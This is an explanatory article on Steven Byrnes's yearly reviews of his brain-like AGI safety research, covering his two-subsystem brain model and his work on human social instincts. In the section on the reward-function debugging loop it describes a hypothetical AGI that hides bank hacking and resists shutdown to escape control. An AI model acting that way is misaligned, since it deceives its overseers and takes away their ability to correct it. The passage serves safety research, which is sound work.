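# Steven Byrnes's yearly reviews of his research on brain-like AGI safety

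## Brain-like AGI and the research that the reviews assess

Steven Byrnes is a physicist who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, a kind of artificial intelligence that nobody has built. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can reason, learn and solve problems across as wide a range of subjects as people can. A brain-like AGI would learn and develop desires using algorithms similar to the human brain's. Byrnes expects somebody to build one eventually. He also expects it to be indifferent to human welfare, and to try to escape human control, unless somebody first invents a way to prevent that. He is trying to find a way through his research on alignment, which he uses to mean giving an AI the motives its designers intended.

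The notes to the podcast episode *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (Brain Inspired, 2022) describe Byrnes as a physicist turned AGI safety researcher. He began working on AGI safety in his free time in 2019. According to his web page, *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, a grant from Beth Barnes and the Centre for Effective Altruism's Donor Lottery Program funded the work from March 2021 to August 2022. Since August 2022 he has been at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit. He publishes mostly as blog posts, many of them on the Alignment Forum, a website for AGI safety research.

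Byrnes posted reviews of his year's research, with plans for the next year, in December of 2022, 2024 and 2025. Each is titled *My AGI safety research*, followed by the years it covers. There is no review for 2023, and at the top of *My AGI safety research—2024 review, ’25 plans* he says he guesses he skipped it. The posts open with a line, which he attributes a little doubtfully to the preacher D. L. Moody, that people should fear failure less than success at something that doesn't matter. *My AGI safety research—2025 review, ’26 plans* and the 2024 post both end by asking anyone who thinks he should spend his time differently to explain why.

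### The series behind the reviews

The reviews assume background knowledge, most of which Byrnes explains in "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", a series of fifteen blog posts he published between January and May 2022. The first post gives definitions and motivation, the next six cover neuroscience, and the rest apply it to AI. In 2025 he turned the series into a 200-page preprint of the same name. Some people had told him that they wanted to cite the series but could not put forum posts in a bibliography, and he had met a couple of people who had printed it out.

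He has revised the series twice, in July 2024 and January 2026. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes the second, more extensive revision. In that revision, he added a survey of who accepts and who rejects his central claim about the brain, and a warning against relying on interpretability, the effort to examine a trained AI's internal workings to find out what it has learned. He also added "reward function design" to the research programmes he recommends, and rated it four stars out of five, or five if the work aims narrowly at alignment.

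Because of these revisions, the series now presents Byrnes's current opinions, which sometimes differ from those he held in 2022. For instance, the thirteenth post now relies on an innate "drive to feel liked / admired", an idea he reached only in late 2023. Each post has a changelog at the bottom, so readers can trace the changes.

### The two subsystems

A small population of neurons in the hypothalamus, a structure deep in the brain, responds when a person is under-nourished, for example after missing lunch. These neurons produce the feeling of hunger, start to reward the brain's cortex for getting food, reduce fertility and growth, and dull pain. Genes specify this circuit, but it contains no information about refrigerators or the sandwich shop on the corner. That knowledge is in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which learns over a lifetime by finding patterns in what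 the person sees and hears, and then patterns among those patterns. The cortex uses what it has learned to work out how to get food.

Byrnes divides the whole brain along this line into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other areas, and makes up over 90% of the brain by volume. Its learning algorithms and general layout are innate, but its adjustable parameters (probably the strengths of connections between neurons) start out random, so its output early in life, perhaps a twitch, is of no use to the animal. Training signals then adjust the parameters until the output becomes useful. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds what programmers call business logic, meaning specific rules for specific purposes, such as getting goosebumps when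 cold or contracting certain muscles in order to vomit.

Some of those rules work without any learning. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error would probably be killed first. Because such responses must work before any learning, each subsystem needs its own sensory input. Visual information goes to the visual cortex, where the mouse or the person learns to recognise things, and separately to the superior colliculus, a cruder processor in the brainstem that responds to a few shapes and movements from the start.

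The word "steering" refers to what the second subsystem does to the first. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, Byrnes asks why a human's cortex learns to do things that help a human and a squirrel's learns to do things that help a squirrel, if both run roughly similar algorithms. His main answer is that they receive different rewards. A human's brainstem might send a reward for high social status, while a squirrel's might send one for burying nuts in autumn. He says this is oversimplified. Similarly, the same machine learning algorithm can become very good at chess or Go, depending on the data and reward that programmers give it.

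Byrnes thinks that the brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for computers. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from reward, and a rule called the reward function determines when the program gets a reward or a penalty and how large it is. In the model-based kind, the program also builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. In his view, the brain's reward function consists of the innate drives, which are genetically specified rewards and penalties. For example, other things equal, eating when hungry is good and pain is bad.

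A drive in this sense differs from a goal such as getting out of debt, which people come to want through a long interaction between innate drives and learned ideas about money and lenders. But Byrnes holds that every goal ultimately comes from innate drives, including the goals people are proud of, such as justice or a friend's welfare. One of his arguments uses MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games by model-based reinforcement learning. If its reward function always returned zero, he points out, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice.

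### What is Byrnes's own and what is common ground

As Byrnes says, the division into two parts is old. He names the neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins, the AI researcher Dileep George and Elon Musk among the people who give similar accounts. But he distinguishes his version from the "triune brain", a theory popular in the 1960s and 1970s in which evolution stacked a mammalian brain and then a human one on top of a reptile's. Biologists have since discarded that theory because the earliest vertebrates already had the precursors of all three layers.

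Several of the components are ordinary neuroscience. Some dopamine neurons respond much like the error signals in reinforcement learning, and rodent studies have linked particular groups of cells in the hypothalamus to particular social behaviours. An Asterisk magazine essay on Byrnes's work cites two examples in mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified a hypothalamic circuit that makes isolation unpleasant and pushes the animal to seek company, and David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found one that helps control mating.

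Researchers disagree about Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch. He calls it a hypothesis in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, and much of his later work depends on it. In his 2026 survey of opinion, which he describes as a caricature, many computational neuroscientists, including Randall O'Reilly, agree with him. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, disagree and think that the cortex comes with evolved modules for particular kinds of thinking. Others hold that evolution "pretrains" the cortex, so that a newborn starts with useful abilities. Neuroscientists have not settled the question.

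His own contribution is the synthesis, along with specific proposals about how the two parts communicate. He suggests, for example, that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do and so connect learned thoughts to innate reactions. The Asterisk essay offers some indirect support for the general picture. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if genes specified many special-purpose rules there and left the cortex fairly generic. But a count of cell types can't show what the rules are, which is what Byrnes wants to find out. The essay's writer, who argued in 2016 that evolution built many separate training signals into the brain, agrees with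 Byrnes on the main point but describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

### The symbol grounding problem

Byrnes cares most about the innate drives called social instincts, the reactions that develop into compassion, friendship, spite and a sense of fairness. These instincts raise a difficulty that hunger does not.

Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, and then says the same thing about Fang. The two thoughts are built from generally the same kinds of data (a voice, a sentence, and the idea of a person who finds you attractive). Yet one may be delightful and the other awkward, and on Byrnes's account the difference in feeling has to come from innate circuits in the Steering Subsystem. It is not obvious how those circuits could tell the two thoughts apart, because he pictures everything the cortex knows as an enormous set of unlabelled entries, such as pattern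 387294 implying pattern 579823 with a confidence of 0.184. One of these patterns stands for Xiu, but it has no label to identify it.

Genes can't supply the label, because you met Xiu during your life, and which of your neurons would represent her wasn't settled until then. Regions of the cortex do specialise, so patterns of sound predictably appear in one place and patterns of sight in another, but this division is far too coarse to separate Xiu from Fang. This is a form of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a thinking system get connected to what they stand for. In Byrnes's version, the question is how innate circuits can respond correctly to learned concepts that reach them without labels.

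The reward for eating lunch is easier to explain. Food touches the tongue, and the brainstem has its own taste processing, so a reward can follow from a signal that involves no learned concept. The brain can then learn which sights and plans tend to precede that signal. Being admired touches no sense organ. To learn the connection between the thought of Xiu and the right reaction, the brain needs a correcting signal that indicates what the right reaction would have been, a point Byrnes presses in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post. An explanation that relies on learning therefore still has to account for the source of that signal.

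In the same post, Byrnes concedes that the puzzle may have no solution, in which case the sensible conclusion would be that the cortex doesn't learn from scratch. He thinks that is wrong, but the problem is as hard as he says only if his hypothesis about learning is at least roughly true. If Pinker and the others are right that the cortex comes with evolved modules for thinking about people, genes could have hardwired connections from those modules to the social instincts, and much of the difficulty would go away.

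According to the 2024 review, a solution would look like readable pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. It would have to fit everyday behaviour, make evolutionary sense, and come with an account of how actual neurons carry it out.

### The slot marked "reward function"

Byrnes thinks AI developers should care how the hypothalamus handles compliments, partly because he expects language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, to stall short of AGI and researchers using brain-like methods to get there instead. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), he argued that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is dramatically easier than understanding it completely. Researchers will need the brain's learning algorithms, and perhaps a few simple drives such as curiosity to get the learning started.

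Byrnes argues that an AGI won't need compassion to be capable. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can master language and science and carry out elaborate plans while apparently lacking some of the usual social instincts. If general intelligence does not depend on those instincts, a race to build AGI gives nobody a reason to work out how they operate. Jeff Hawkins, who shares Byrnes's two-part picture of the brain, argues that copying the cortex is safe because the cortex by itself has no goals. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to run a cortex by itself. He expects a working AGI to have both parts, and says that whether it is dangerous depends on the part Hawkins leaves out.

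So the developers will have to write a reward function in their source code. At first, almost any reward function will do. If they want an AI to make money, they can reward it for increases in a bank balance. If it misbehaves, they can switch it off, change the reward or the training, and try again. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop, and he thinks it will keep producing impressive results and profits for quite a while. The loop fails when the AI becomes good enough at planning to try to avoid being switched off. An AI that wants a larger bank balance, and can foresee that its programmers would shut it down for hacking the bank, has a reason to hide what it is doing until they can no longer stop it.

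Byrnes hopes that the developers will then search the published literature for a reward function that still works, and will find clear explanations and usable ideas. This is how he hopes ideas from blog posts could end up in the source code of a future AGI. The 2025 review repeats the 2024 review's argument almost word for word. He presents it as contingency planning for one scenario, and adds that many unrelated things could also go wrong.

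Byrnes gives too little weight to the condition that developers must notice the problem before it is too late. By his own description, the problem may be an AI that hides the danger from them. They could still learn of the danger from theory, or from weaker systems that hide things badly. But then the literature has to include a persuasive case that something is wrong, as well as guidance on what to do about it.

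Since at least 2022, Byrnes has had two general ideas for what the literature should recommend. Plan Type 1, which he called "controlled AGI" in 2022, is to align an AI by acting directly on what it wants, so that it wants, for example, to obey the law or to invent a better solar cell. Plan Type 2, which he called "social-instinct AGI", is to give the AI a reward function inspired by human social instincts and let its wants develop from there. The second plan can't start until somebody knows how those instincts work, which Byrnes did not know in 2022.

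## The 2022 review: how do human social instincts work?

In 2022, Byrnes set out to learn how the innate circuits behind compassion, spite, friendship and the other social instincts work, which is the question Plan Type 2 depends on. From late summer on, he spent a little under half his working time on it. In his December review, his answer was "I still don't know", but he could explain why he thought the question mattered and how he planned to answer it.

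### How he spent the year

Writing the introductory series took up almost all of his working time until May. He hadn't planned to write it. In late 2021 he was working on a technical post when he realised that it relied on many beliefs and terms that nobody else would understand. He started a background section, which grew to the length of a book and covered almost everything he had worked out since 2019.

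He got little research done in late spring and summer. He caught up on tasks he had put off, went to two conferences, took a family holiday and moved to the Astera Institute at Jed McCaleb's invitation. Everyone in his family also caught COVID. Nobody had a bad case, but he lost time to childcare.

For the rest of the year, he estimated that he spent 45% of his time on his main project, 45% on other research and 10% on outreach. Much of the other research was scattered, including emails, blog comments and things he had been wanting to say. In one of the larger pieces, which he published in parts, he tried to think through what people should do with AGI once they can build it. One part was about whether AGIs would be conscious, and another was about defending the world against out-of-control AGIs. He hoped to write a follow-up to the part on defense.

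He also wondered how to raise an AGI. If programmers bring one up in virtual reality and then give it access to the real world, it might keep treating the virtual world as the real one. Raising it in a robot body could avoid this, but he couldn't see how that would be practical, and he didn't know whether there was a third option.

He finds outreach stressful and doubts he is especially good at it. He makes an exception for neuroscientists, because he thinks he is unusually well placed to talk to some of them. Late in the year he prepared an hour-long talk based on the series and offered to give it to anyone who didn't need him to travel.

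### Predicting what an agent will want

Byrnes made a modest argument for studying social instincts and a bolder one. The modest argument is that studying them would help start a science that doesn't exist yet, one that makes predictions of the form X + Y → Z, where X is an agent's reward function, Y is its training environment, and Z is what the agent is trying to do once it has grown up. For a person, X is innate drives and Y is life experience.

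A chimpanzee raised from birth by a loving human family has an upbringing close to that of a human child in the same house, but it grows up to care about very different things. Byrnes notes in the series that such stories often end with somebody losing a limb. The chimpanzee has different innate drives, and affection and sensible boundaries don't make up for that. Upbringing matters too. People in past centuries had much the same innate drives as people today, but many of them grew up to think slavery was acceptable, and most people today do not. These comparisons are rough. A mature science would let us predict what someone would come to care about from a precise list of their drives and a description of their upbringing.

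Nobody has a complete example to test such a science on. Y and Z are at least roughly known for billions of humans, but nobody can write down X. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would know X exactly, since they would have written it, but nobody has built one, so there is no Z to observe. If Byrnes could work out the human X, researchers would have their first complete examples.

He conceded that the science would still be very hard. He didn't discuss another limitation of human examples, which is that people all have roughly the same X. Comparing them would mostly teach researchers about the effects of upbringing, but AI programmers need to know what happens when they change the reward function. Unusual people might therefore be the most useful to study. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes writes that the desire to feel liked and admired varies a lot from person to person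 and seems to be almost absent in some psychopaths. If he is right, studying those psychopaths would show how people turn out when one term of the reward function is missing.

### Borrowing from the human reward function

The bolder argument is that AGI developers could use ideas from human social instincts, which is Plan Type 2. In 2022 Byrnes was somewhat more optimistic about this plan than about Plan Type 1, because many people care about other people, whereas there is no example in nature of an AGI whose wants somebody has successfully controlled.

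Byrnes didn't want developers to copy human instincts wholesale, for two reasons. First, some of the instincts are bad. They make people jealous, entitled and competitive about status, which nobody needs in an AGI. Second, human instincts produce decent adults in combination with a human life. An AGI probably won't have a human body or grow up in a human community, so even a perfect copy of the instincts could lead to a result that nobody wanted.

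Developers could try to keep the good instincts and remove the bad ones. Byrnes guessed that this was possible, since he would have been surprised if the circuit behind jealousy overlapped much with the one behind compassion for friends. But he worried about side effects. For instance, if a sense of fairness develops from the same innate reactions as jealousy, an AGI that never felt jealous might not care about fairness either. He also doubted that anybody would ever decode the instincts completely, and thought it more realistic to hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour.

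All of this makes it harder to argue that the AGI would be safe. If an AGI resembled a human in every respect, its developers could expect it to behave as humans do. They can't expect that of an AGI with edited drives, a strange childhood and perhaps ten times as many virtual neurons as a brain has real ones. To argue that it would be safe, they would need to understand in detail how drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions. Byrnes's sketch of that argument left a gap in the middle for "a whole, yet-to-be-written, textbook".

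That textbook is the science of X + Y → Z. The bolder argument therefore depends on the modest one, because developers can't safely borrow from the human reward function until somebody can predict what a modified version will do in an unfamiliar environment. Knowing how the instincts work would be necessary, but a lot of the work would remain.

### Whether publishing the answer would be dangerous

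One reader asked in the comments whether Byrnes would publish everything he learned. The reader worried that publishing it all might make AIs more socially skilled or increase "s-risks", risks of suffering on an enormous scale.

Byrnes expected to publish his findings on social instincts. He argued that these instincts mainly affect what an agent wants and have little effect on what it can do. A mechanic can learn to manipulate an engine without having any instincts about engines, and an AI could similarly learn to manipulate people without social instincts. He saw a small chance that an explanation of the instincts would make no sense without a detailed account of the brain's learning algorithm, which could help somebody build AGI sooner. In that case, he would publish as much as he safely could.

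The reader's main fear was that a developer might carelessly put the published reward function into an AI, assume that nothing else was needed, and create "super-hell" (the reader admitted to exaggerating). Byrnes had warned against this kind of unthinking copying. It could be worse than building an AI that is indifferent to people, because an AI with a warped interest in people might have a reason to keep them alive and suffering.

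In reply, Byrnes asked what would happen if nobody decoded the instincts. He thinks programmers will use fairly obvious methods that give an AGI motives with a "vague distorted relationship to humans and human values", whether or not he publishes anything. He mostly doesn't expect the essentially random goal that many people predict, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If he is right, the danger exists already, and he would rather give programmers more understanding and control.

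His answer is reasonable if he is right about what programmers will do by default. If AGIs would otherwise be indifferent to people, publishing a half-understood recipe for making them care could create the danger the reader described. Byrnes said reasonable people could disagree about the balance. He had written notes on the considerations for each side but offered them by email instead of posting them, so other readers of the exchange couldn't judge them.

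### Whether an AI's compassion would extend to humans

Another commenter first asked whether people stay kind when they gain great power, then doubted that human instincts would make an AI kind to humans at all. People feel a lot of empathy for each other, less for apes, even less for the mammals they farm, and almost none for microbes. They seem to be nice to others in proportion to how similar those others are to them. An AGI that followed the same rule would be nice to other AGIs, but it might regard humans, who would be very different from it and much weaker, the way humans regard microbes.

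Byrnes didn't think similarity was what mattered. Dogs can be nice to humans and goats, which look, sound and smell nothing like dogs, and he doubted that dogs have much idea what they are. He suggested that people like elephants because they have cute faces and move in a cute way.

Byrnes guessed that the brainstem uses simple rules to detect things that deserve a social reaction. The human brainstem's face detector, for example, seems to respond mostly to three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle. In an AGI, programmers could replace such a detector with an ordinary image classifier and set it to respond to whatever they liked. He thought it would be easy to make an AGI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting, and programmers could use the same method to direct its compassion toward humans.

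An image classifier can only respond to what is in view, though, and much human kindness is towards people who are somewhere else. In the thirteenth post, Byrnes suggests that whenever the brainstem detects a person, it trains one of the Thought Assessors, the circuits that link learned thoughts to innate reactions. That Thought Assessor could then learn to respond to the thought of a person. But the programmers would be choosing only the training examples, and would have to hope that the AGI generalised from them correctly, to every human and to nothing else.

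Byrnes worried as much about an AGI that felt compassion for microbes or teddy bears as about one that felt none for people. He also worried that adult social emotions might develop only after many conversations with real people, which would be a slow and expensive way to train an AGI. His other concern was that the emotions might come as a package, so that removing envy would ruin the rest.

### Why he thought he could make progress

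One reason Byrnes gave for spending so much time on social instincts was that hardly anyone else was studying them. Neuroscientists put orders of magnitude more effort into how the cortex models the world than into the social circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Those who think in terms of algorithms would probably be best at studying these circuits, but they are especially likely to choose the cortex. Another project, AIntelope, was aimed at the same general problem but used very different methods, which Byrnes hoped would eventually complement his own.

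Byrnes would like neuroscientists to reverse their priorities, because if they work out the cortex first, they will help people build AGI before anybody knows what reward function to give it.

He also thought the problem was solvable. He expected people to have social circuits like those researchers had found in rodents. His assumption that the cortex learns from scratch narrowed the search, since it excluded any theory in which genes connect an instinct directly to a learned concept. He found it encouraging that he could still think of mechanisms that would work.

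But these circuits are hard to study. The hypothalamus is small and deep inside the brain, and the neuroscientist Cornelius Gross, whom Byrnes quotes, said in 2018 that it is hard to see in humans with imaging methods such as fMRI. Some researchers may have stayed away because they thought progress was unlikely, so the lack of competition is weaker evidence of a good opportunity than it first appears.

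### The four steps

Byrnes divided the project into four steps, which he labelled (A) to (D):

- (A) Propose pseudocode that could produce a known social instinct.
- (B) Read the literature on the hypothalamus and brainstem to learn what circuits are there.
- (C) Match the proposed pseudocode to the actual circuits.
- (D) Find experiments that would settle whether the match is right.

The thirteenth post includes some practice attempts at (A), one of them about geese. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a prominent object, usually its mother but sometimes a boot or a box, and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that when a crude image processor in the gosling's Steering Subsystem detects something roughly mother-like, it sends a training signal to one Thought Assessor, which learns to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. When the critical period ends,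 the training signal stops and the Thought Assessor stays as it is. Its output goes to a fixed place in the Steering Subsystem, where genes can link it to a reward for staying close. An innate reward thus becomes attached to one individual goose, even though the gosling's genes don't specify what she looks like.

A commenter pointed out that the rest of the gosling's brain keeps learning, so the patterns that represent its mother may change until the frozen Thought Assessor no longer recognises them. The same could happen in an AGI whose kindness depended on a similar mechanism, and the AGI would be learning much faster. Byrnes wasn't sure whether this was a problem or how to fix it. The Thought Assessor could retrain itself whenever it detected the mother with high confidence, which might keep it accurate or make it "gradually go off the rails".

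His main example in 2022 was envy, for which he used a mechanism he now calls transient empathetic simulation. When you see a man get punched in the stomach, some of the patterns active in your cortex are the same as if somebody had punched you, so your brain sends a weak, brief signal to cringe. This gives the Steering Subsystem information about how another person feels, in a form that innate circuits can use. A very simple rule for envy could then penalize you when you are unhappy and such a signal indicates that somebody else is happy.

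By July 2024, Byrnes doubted that envy was a social instinct. Suppose Sally has a juice box and another child doesn't. Seeing Sally's juice makes the other child think about juice, and wanting something you can't have is frustrating. An empty shelf in a shop can cause the same frustration, and nobody calls that envy. Either a social instinct or ordinary frustration can explain why the child is upset. It is therefore quite easy to write pseudocode that fits everyday behaviour, and Byrnes needs the other three steps to find out whether it describes the brain.

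In the second half of 2022, he spent almost all of his time on the main project on (B). He read about the hypothalamus, the amygdala and other brain regions, and tidied up his account of how the brain does reinforcement learning, correcting some mistakes in the series. *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* lists his September 2022 review of a book on the hypothalamus and its hormones, and his October notes on mirror neurons, which some researchers have used to explain empathy. The reading gave him a better idea of what to look for and where.

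Byrnes had not started on (D), and he suspected it would prove intractable. Researchers can run experiments on a rat's hypothalamus that they can't run on a person's. If human social instincts differ from a rat's in important ways, the decisive experiments may be impossible. He still thought the project would be worthwhile, because several plausible theories of human social instincts would be much better than none.

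Several unconfirmed theories would be less useful than he suggests. The modest argument depends on knowing which X humans actually have, because a wrong guess would give researchers a false example to build their science on. Developers could still try any of the theories as a reward function for an AI, since a reward function needn't match the human one to work. But Byrnes was hopeful about Plan Type 2 partly because human instincts demonstrably produce people who care about each other. That evidence only supports the reward function people really have, so developers who used an unconfirmed theory would need another reason to trust it.

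For 2023, Byrnes planned to divide his time much as he had since the summer. Within the main project, he had read enough to start spending more time on (A) and (C).

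## 2023 and 2024: a skipped review and a first proposed answer

Byrnes wrote no review for 2023, so the record of that year is in his individual posts. *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* lists 25 posts from 2023 among its highlights. About half cover neuroscience subjects, such as schizophrenia and the anatomy of smell, with no obvious bearing on AI safety. In others he argued about AI with people including Yann LeCun, whose plan for an autonomous machine intelligence he thought had an unsolved alignment problem.

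Two pieces of Byrnes's work in 2023 dealt directly with social instincts. In August he published pseudocode for laughter, and late in the year he guessed that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired. He spent most of 2024 working out how a brain could implement that drive, which led to his first proposed answer to the question he had set himself in 2022.

### Laughter as a warm-up

Byrnes calls *A Theory of Laughter* "mainly just a warm-up". He picked laughter because he expected it to need much simpler pseudocode than the pursuit of status. He didn't think laughter mattered for safety in itself, since an AGI that laughed could still kill everyone.

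His account of why laughter evolved comes from a book by Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson. On this theory, human laughter is a play signal, like a dog's play bow. Young animals play-fight and chase each other as practice for dangerous situations. Because a play fight looks like a real one, it can turn into one, and both animals may get hurt. Play signals make that less likely. Rats have one too, an ultrasonic chirp that they make when they play and when researchers tickle them.

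In the pseudocode, you laugh when two conditions hold at once. The Steering Subsystem must have some evidence that the stakes are high, of the kind that raises your heart rate, and stronger evidence that the stakes are low, of the kind that calms you down. If a parent tickles a child's neck, the touch is startling, but the child knows that the parent is safe. If the tickling gets too intense, the evidence of danger outweighs the evidence of safety, and the child stops laughing and pushes the hand away. You can't tickle yourself because your own touch doesn't startle you.

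The first version of the post had a third condition, evidence of being in company. Byrnes included it partly because Robert Provine had found that people laugh 30 times less when they are alone. An autistic person who read a draft told him that this didn't match their experience. The comment bothered him, but he was confused about social instincts at the time and put it aside. Over the next year, he came to think that this innate evidence of company is especially likely to be absent in autistic people. His pseudocode would then predict that autistic people never laugh, which is obviously false, so he deleted the condition in December 2024.

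The theory was therefore specific enough for someone to find a mistake in it. The two remaining conditions are harder to test, because Byrnes can easily answer almost any counterexample. He admits he would tell a critic that the pseudocode is oversimplified, or that "high-stakes" is only the nearest English word for the real signal. He says it would be "totally fair" for the critic to call this special pleading.

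Finding the neurons would be a better test, and he tried to identify them from published research. Rats still play much as usual after surgeons remove their cortex, which suggests that the circuit is in the Steering Subsystem. One candidate was the parvafox nucleus, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus. In a 2016 experiment, destroying it reduced rodents' laughter by more than a factor of ten. But when other researchers stimulated those cells, the results suggested a role in defensive behaviour. The cells might supply the evidence of danger that laughter needs, or the 2016 experiment might have damaged the real laughter circuit beside them.

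Byrnes concluded that the right cells were probably ones nobody had studied, and he proposed an experiment to find them. Researchers had recently identified a part of the midbrain involved in rat laughter. A laboratory could trace which groups of cells send signals to it, then examine each group.

### The drive to feel liked or admired

*My AGI safety research—2024 review, ’25 plans* describes two problems that had been blocking Byrnes. He had suspected for years that social instincts depend on transient empathetic simulation, the brief echo of another person's feeling that his 2022 rule for envy relied on. But he had no convincing example of a specific social instinct in which a particular simulation triggered a particular innate reaction, with results that made sense both in evolution and in everyday life. He came to doubt even the envy example. He also didn't understand in any detail how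 a brain could make such a simulation trigger a reaction.

He made progress on the first problem in late 2023, while writing a series of posts on valence, his term for how motivating or aversive a thought is. The fourth post, which he replaced in June 2024 with *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, is about the valence of thoughts about people. If the thought of Alice has positive valence for Beth, Beth "likes / admires" Alice. He uses both words because neither is quite right by itself. A king may like and trust an adviser without admiring him in the ordinary sense, and you may like a cartoon character only as somebody to laugh at.

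Byrnes guessed that the brain has an innate rule about other people's opinions. Suppose you admire Tom, and you imagine him thinking about you. You imagine his thought having some valence *v* for him, positive if he likes you and negative if he doesn't. Under this rule, your brain gives your own thought a valence of roughly *k* × *v*, where *k* is larger the more you admire Tom. So you would find it rewarding to imagine that Tom is impressed with you, even if the real Tom wouldn't be.

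Byrnes argues that the desire for approval comes from an innate drive, rather than from learning that good things happen when other people like us. His reasons are that the desire starts early in life, appears reliably, and varies in strength from person to person. These facts are weak evidence, because all small children depend on adults' goodwill. They would all have reason to learn early that being liked helps them, and some might learn it better than others.

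Byrnes's better argument is that people can't stop caring about approval even when it will bring them nothing else. A merely learned strategy should weaken then. He also mentions, more tentatively, that high-functioning sociopaths are unusually willing to make people pity them to get favours. Pity isn't admiration, so most people's reluctance to seek it may come from a drive that sociopaths lack.

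The guess gave Byrnes an example to work on but left the second problem unsolved. A commenter on the original version of the fourth post objected that innate circuits couldn't reward this thought in particular, because nothing in their input distinguishes it from other thoughts. This is the symbol grounding problem again, and Byrnes replied that he hoped to prove the commenter wrong with a detailed model.

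First he had to sort out his confusion about social status, which he did in two posts in March 2024 and the rewritten valence post in June. He spent the rest of the year looking for a mechanism, and many of his leads were mostly dead ends. In April he suggested that the brain might recognise an empathetic simulation by where a person's spatial attention is, an idea he now calls wrong. Another lead grew into an eight-part series about how people understand their own minds, with posts on trance, hallucinations and the sense of free will.

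### Whether empathy needs a special mechanism

Beren Millidge argued in a 2023 post that empathy arises by default from the way mammalian brains learn, which would mean there is no separate mechanism to look for. On his account, the brain learns to predict reward from the patterns in its model of the world. The pattern for eating something yourself overlaps with the pattern for somebody else eating it, so the brain also predicts some reward when somebody else eats. Even an animal with a purely selfish reward function would then care a little about others, and evolution would only have to adjust this tendency, for instance so that it doesn't extend to rivals.

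If Millidge is right, a brain-like AGI might develop some empathy by default, and there would be less need to work out how the hypothalamus works. Byrnes thinks Millidge's argument is "really obviously flawed", and explains why in *Against empathy-by-default* (October 2024) by comparing tofu with feta.

A child who likes tofu might expect to like feta, because they look similar and you can pick up both with a fork. After one bite, the child forms a separate opinion of feta, and no adult likes one because of the other. Byrnes argues that it is just as easy to learn the difference between eating tofu and watching your friend Ahmed eat it, since only eating it fills you up. Similarly, a baby who loves hugs might briefly enjoy seeing somebody else get one, but the baby's brain soon corrects the mistake because the sight doesn't produce the touch that made hugs rewarding.

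This is a strong argument against the idea that overlap alone can sustain empathy. But the overlap itself is permanent, as Byrnes agrees. Some of the neurons active when you feel happy are also active when you think about Ahmed being happy. Byrnes also accepts that evolution might have produced something that stops the brain from correcting the spillover, and says that Millidge made a similar but slightly vague point in his reply. The two therefore disagree less than the title of Byrnes's post suggests. Byrnes mainly argues that something must have evolved to make use of the overlap, and that researchers should try to say exactly what it is.

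One commenter expected a different argument for empathy by default, which is that people are hard to predict and the easiest way to do it is to simulate them with your own brain, which produces similar feelings in you. Byrnes agrees that such simulations happen by default, but he denies that they make anybody kind, since a torturer can use them too. As an example, another commenter said that after a sudden comeback in an online strategy game, he imagines his opponent's dismay and chuckles.

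A third commenter suggested that children learn empathy because their own welfare depends on other people's. Byrnes replied that people drop childhood habits when their circumstances change. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, for example, but he started driving without hesitation once he was old enough. He added that teenagers are known for not caring how their parents feel, even while they still depend on them. The commenter answered that being nice to people keeps paying off in almost every environment, so the brain has no reason to unlearn it. Byrnes's driving example doesn't address that point, but the commenter's theory explains kindness that might be repaid better than it explains kindness nobody will notice.

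Byrnes also had to explain why people tense their stomachs when they see somebody else get punched. If brains are good at telling other people's experiences from their own, they should learn to stop. He answered that the brain devotes perhaps 10,000 times more neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad than to judging whether to cringe. Needless cringing also does little harm, so if a flash in the corner of your eye has a 2% chance of meaning that something is about to hit you, it is worth cringing every time.

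That answer is plausible, but it weakens an example he used in 2022 to introduce transient empathetic simulation. If people cringe when they see someone punched because their brains leave a harmless mistake uncorrected, the cringe is weak evidence for an evolved mechanism that detects other people's feelings.

### The parts of the proposed mechanism

In November 2024, Byrnes proposed such a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he subtitled "a sketch". Unlike his 2022 practice attempts, it is a hypothesis about how people's brains actually work.

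The mechanism starts with innate detectors in the brainstem that respond to simple signs of a human being, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. A mouse's brainstem similarly responds to the sight and smell of other mice. Byrnes proposes that these detectors all switch on a single "thinking of a conspecific" signal in the Steering Subsystem. A conspecific is a member of the same species, so in people the signal means roughly "I'm thinking about a person".

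The detectors work only when another person is present to be seen, heard or touched. As in Byrnes's 2022 account, a Thought Assessor trained on these moments extends the signal to absent people. In the same way, hearing about a spider behind you can make you jumpy before you see it.

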